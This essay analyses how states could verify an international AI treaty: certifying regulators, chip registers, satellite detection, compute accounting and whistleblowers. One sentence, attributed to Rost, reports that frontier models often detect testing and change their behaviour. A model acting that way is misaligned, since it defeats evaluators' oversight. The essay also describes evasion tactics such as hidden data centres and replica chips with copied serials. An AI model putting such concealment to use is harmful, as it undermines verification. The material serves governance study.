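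A passing score would show only that the staff could do the work, so the certifier would also need evidence that they did it. It could ask for a list of unannounced visits and compare it with the data centres' entry logs. The FAA's inspectors seldom arrived at Boeing unannounced. A certifier could find a similar pattern in an afternoon from the dates and times of visits.

Joint inspections would let the certifier watch A's inspectors at work. On the morning of the visit, the certifier would choose a site from the register and send an observer with them. The observer would need to see what the inspectors did, but not necessarily what was on the company's screens. The observer would note whether they asked for the original training logs or accepted a slide presentation, whether anyone compared the number of chips with the declaration, and what happened if an engineer refused to answer. Inspectors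 would no doubt be unusually thorough while being observed, so a poor performance would be very informative, while a good one would show what they could do but not what they usually did.

The certifier should also hear from the companies' employees. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised confidential channels for employees who report serious risks. An employee could tell the certifier that officials had ignored a warning, which the regulator is unlikely to report itself.

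A would certainly withhold some material, often for good reasons. The certifier could read sensitive files at the regulator's office, take no copies, and let A hide technical details. It should publish how much A refused to show, just as OPCW inspectors must report on the access they receive during a challenge inspection. B could then tell whether A's government had hidden a few algorithms or its own decisions. If A allowed them, direct technical checks on chips and training runs could test some of the claims in the files.

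### Whether a certifier would ever fail the United States or China

The main objection to certification is that no international body would dare fail the United States or China. Other bodies have been lenient with powerful states. FATF has never put the United States on its grey list, and the Working Group on Bribery responded more mildly to the American pause in enforcement than to Spain's slow reforms.

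The IAIO would be under more pressure than either of those bodies, because its trade limits would hurt the countries that imposed them. If the United States failed its assessment, all certified states would have to stop importing American AI, which many of their companies and public services use. The members would be more likely to change the rule than to obey it. Both the assessors and the American government would know this before the assessors wrote their report.

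China raises a different difficulty, because its rivals might be too eager to fail it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over atomic energy or aviation. They suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would make membership more attractive to the United States and China, but it would also give both influence over their own assessments. Barring states from voting on their own cases would help only a little, because the two could agree to pass each other.

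One reply is that bodies do criticise powerful states when the criticism doesn't trigger an automatic penalty. For example, FATF gave the United States its lowest grades on company ownership, and B could have read those findings.

The IAIO could therefore publish separate grades for inspections, testing, incident reporting and penalties, rather than an overall pass or fail. Each party would decide how to respond. If American supervision of testing got a low grade, the EU might test American models more thoroughly before allowing their sale. That would inconvenience American companies, which might then ask their government to improve its supervision. The EU could also carry out this threat without much harm to itself.

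This version weakens the proposal. Trading partners might treat a small state with a poor grade harshly but require only extra tests from a large one, and governments would still be tempted to leave enforcement to others. Even so, when importers distrust a state's supervision, measures they can bear are more credible than a ban that none of them would impose.

Certification might also be worth having even if it worked only for countries other than the United States and China. A developer that disliked its own government's rules might rent computing power abroad and train its next model in a country with a new data centre and an inexperienced regulator. A certifier could find weaknesses in that country's supervision and help to fix them. But B would still worry most about companies in the United States and China, the two countries best able to reject a bad grade, and it would want evidence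 about those companies that does not come through their governments.

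## Checking companies and chips without relying on the regulator

If B could see which chips A's companies own and what they run on them, it might not need to trust A's regulator. Much of the technical research on AI verification pursues this idea. Scher and Thiergart argue that access to data centres can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task by how a company could cheat. The company could misreport what it did with known chips. It could report a training run truthfully and hope nobody notices that the run breaks a rule. It could do undeclared work in a known data centre, or it could use a hidden one. B has to guard against all four, because a careful cheat will choose the one B is least likely to detect. Suppose B would catch 90 per cent of violations of the first three kinds but only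 20 per cent of those in hidden data centres. Its chance of catching a careful cheat would then be about 20 per cent.

### A treaty with foreign inspectors on site

The most ambitious plan of this kind is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic if it comes too soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft and defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ban is strict, since developers had already trained at least 50 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

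The draft would also require states to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Each state would submit a register of these chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. States would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and could destroy them only under supervision.

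B would rely on A's regulator much less under these rules than under a system that certifies regulators. But A's officials would still do much of the searching for chips, by tracing sales, questioning technicians and investigating smugglers. Foreign inspectors would accompany them and could demand further inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that this might not be enough if a state deliberately undermined its own search. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

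### Finding the data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and gets rid of the heat through cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the sort of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets use, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

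Satellites could help to enforce a high treaty limit but would probably miss a breach of a low one. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as in the earlier example, 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. The container of 100 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 in the same time. A company could also get around a high limit by spreading the work over several small sites.

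Electricity records are ambiguous too, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. To hide a data centre, a government could put it underground, pump its heat into a large body of water or place it inside a power station, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected if a state actively concealed them.

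B could look for the chips instead of the buildings. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 200 clusters of 5,000 chips each, the size that worried Scher and Thiergart. Intelligence agencies may know where many of these chips are, but B would have trouble proving it to anyone else.

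### Matching shipments with declared chips

Matching chips by serial number would avoid many of the transfer discrepancies found in the chemical declarations. Suppose a supplier state reports that it shipped 200,000 chips to A at a steady pace over three years, and A declares 182,000 in licensed data centres. B wants to know what happened to the other 18,000.

Some chips will have failed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. In the example, the average chip has been in A for a year and a half. Other chips will still be on their way, and the example assumes that a chip takes two months to get from the supplier into a working server. Apart from the replacement rate, the numbers in the example are invented.

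| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped to A | 200,000 |
| Declared in licensed data centres | 182,000 |
| Gap | 18,000 |
| Losses: failed and replaced | about 1,350 |
| Delays: in transit or in a warehouse | about 11,100 |
| Unexplained stock | about 5,550 |

There are enough unexplained chips for one cluster of 5,000, but B shouldn't accuse A yet. If installation took three months instead of two, about 16,700 chips would be in transit, which would account for all the unexplained ones. B can check this by waiting, because a delayed chip's serial number should appear in a later declaration. If a chip is still missing after a year, it is probably not just late.

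B would learn more about A's supervision from A's response than from the gap itself. A good regulator could quickly produce warehouse addresses, destruction certificates and a list of buyers too small to need a licence. If the regulator first heard about the missing chips from B, it was probably licensing data centres without checking where the rest of the country's chips went. It would look even worse if the regulator refused to visit an importer that had bought most of the missing chips.

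The match would miss chips that A made itself and chips smuggled in through a third country. A could also close the gap by declaring chips that aren't there. If it added 5,550 false entries to its register, inspectors who checked 100 entries at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one, but they would still have to recognise the fake. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers.

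Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and to look for signs of tampering on its labels. A cheaper check would be to name a few serial numbers and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby embassy within a day or two. Software could also time a chip's replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Timing works only once the chip is installed and connected, so it couldn't locate a chip stored in a warehouse.

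### What the chips are doing

Once B knows where the chips are, it has to find out what the company used them for. The main proposal is to compare the chip-hours a data centre had available with the chip-hours accounted for by the work the company reports. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the company reports work that used 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 could have supplied about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half the draft treaty's limit. But if the same amount went unexplained for three months in a row, the company would have had enough for a banned run.

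The company could also invent work to fill the hours. To let inspectors check for this, it could save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, start from the earlier copy, repeat the reported steps with the same data, and check whether they get the later copy. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to arrange.

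Devices attached to the chips' network cables or power supply could produce a record that the company didn't write. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a cluster, but does not address undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure comes from co-operative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software on a company that was trying to disguise its work.

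Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group with a slow outside connection can still run models for users, but it can't efficiently train a model together with other groups. Scher and Thiergart like this option because it requires no access to the company's code. The limit may not work for long, though, because newer training methods need far less communication between chips.

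### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Employees can reveal things that meters don't record. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 87 per cent if 200 people know, but about 18 per cent if 20 do. A government running a secret project would therefore keep the team small.

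A state might also stop employees from contacting foreigners. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview staff regularly and in person, so that talking to an inspector would not in itself identify anyone as an informant. They also suggest paying for good information, as American financial regulators do. After three insiders reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money, the bank paid $415 million to settle, and the insiders received $83 million between them. An AI company's employee might be charged with espionage for giving inspectors similar information, so a treaty would need to protect informants from their own government, and probably offer them somewhere else to live.

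B's intelligence agencies can work without A's permission, but other parties can't easily check their findings. Even an ally may reject those findings, as Japan did over Toshiba. B would do better to pass a secret report to the inspectors privately, as it could with a certifier, and let the inspectors collect evidence that everyone can examine.

### What B could use now

These estimates come mostly from Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, Avellar and Grunewald and Ansari:

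| Evidence | What B could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips | Whether declared chips are where A says they are | Now, if A admits the inspectors |
| Satellite images and energy data | Whether A has large undeclared sites | Now, but weak against small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially anything that insiders know | Now, with uncertain results |
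| Shipping records and reply times | Whether chips have gone missing, and roughly where connected ones are | Within about a year |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether reported work explains how the company used its chips | Needs research; the quickest version could take under two years to design and test |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a training run happened as the company reported | Needs research and a data centre that both sides trust |
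| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. By these estimates, if chip companies started work on built-in meters in January 2027, the meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. The estimates date from 2024, and in late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people visiting data centres and asking questions.

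### What direct checks miss

If all of these methods worked perfectly, B could tell whether A's companies had kept to a limit on the size of training runs, and would have little reason to examine A's regulator. For a treaty that contained only such a limit, direct checks would be better evidence than any audit of the regulator.

But a treaty might also include rules that take judgement to apply. For example, A's regulator might license a model on condition that the company first fixes a flaw that lets users plan attacks on power grids. Records from the chips could show that the company did more training, but not whether the training fixed the flaw or whether the regulator checked before it allowed the release. If an engineer had warned the regulator about the flaw months earlier, the records would be the same whether officials investigated the warning or ignored it.

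Direct checks also can't show how well a company tested its model. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe could eventually confirm that the company ran a particular test on a particular model and reported the true score. B would still have to decide whether the test was any good, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests of AI risks are limited. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that they don't cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement.

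### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Many proposals for AI treaties take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) objects that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material, but nobody can measure an AI system's capabilities in the same way. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Unlike nuclear material, frontier models can also often tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, according to Rost.

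Inspectors can count chips and operations even if they can't measure capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. But better training methods make any fixed limit on computing less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, the same rate as in the earlier example. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and compliance with that restriction is much harder to verify than a chip count.

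Ansari offers a different reply, arguing that nuclear safeguards rely on making interference likely to leave evidence, not on equipment that nobody can break. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips to give false readings, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical, and inspectors could examine a sample. This is a good answer to doubts about the hardware, but it doesn't meet Rost's objection, because even an accurate meter doesn't show what the finished model can do.

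Nuclear verification has also been less reliable than the comparison suggests. In Iraq, inspectors missed the secret nuclear sites partly because they concentrated on declared facilities. Good measurements don't guarantee a response either. The agency's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations took place. Rost's argument seems right for a treaty that requires models to be safe, but much weaker for one that only limits how much computing goes into them.

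### Access to secrets

The main political obstacle is the risk to companies' secrets, which is also why Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to home regulators. Under the draft treaty, a company planning a run that needs approval would have to show the treaty's technical staff all of its training code and data. Inspectors could not take storage devices away, but a skilled engineer among them could remember useful ideas. It is hard to imagine the American government letting Chinese inspectors watch its leading company at work, or China letting American inspectors do the same, unless both governments were very frightened of what the models might do.

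Some chips could reduce the problem because they can run a program in a locked area that neither side can look into. An inspector could test a secret model there and receive only a result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to be able to break into current versions of these locked areas, and a state would also have to trust whoever made the chips. China would have good reason to worry about hidden functions in an American chip, and even more reason to worry about a chip that a foreign government could switch off.

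B could probably learn where the chips are more easily than what they do. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and a rival gains much less from a data centre's address than from the training code used there. A treaty could start with chip registers and site visits, then add checks on workloads as the technology improved. Until then, B would depend on A's regulator to look at the code.

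### Using direct checks to test the regulator

Direct checks can also sample the regulator's work. Suppose A's regulator reports on 40 data centres, and an international team picks eight at random and repeats the inspections. If ten of the reports are wrong, the team has about a 92 per cent chance of visiting at least one of those sites. If only two are wrong, the chance is 36 per cent. As with chemical plants, random visits are better at exposing widespread carelessness than at exposing a single protected site. The team could therefore check the leading company's sites every time and choose only the others at random.

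The regulator should file its reports before it knows which sites the team will visit. If the team then finds a large undeclared run, B can ask why A didn't report it. Baker and colleagues argue that a government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own territory before an international body does, so its silence could indicate complicity. The silence could also mean that the company fooled the regulator or that nobody at the regulator could read the logs. B would need to see the regulator's files and talk to its staff to find out which explanation is right.

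The two kinds of evidence are most useful together when the regulator orders a company to do something. Suppose it halts a training run on 3 March because the model failed a safety test, and lets it resume on 2 April. The regulator's file would contain the failed test, the order and the reasons for lifting it. Network or power records would show whether the run stayed stopped between those dates. A regulator could invent the file, and a company could pause a run for other reasons, but a match between the file and the records would be hard to explain unless the order was real, especially if the model belonged to A's leading company. The devices that would keep such records aren't ready, so for now B would have to ask to have an inspector in the data centre the day after the order.
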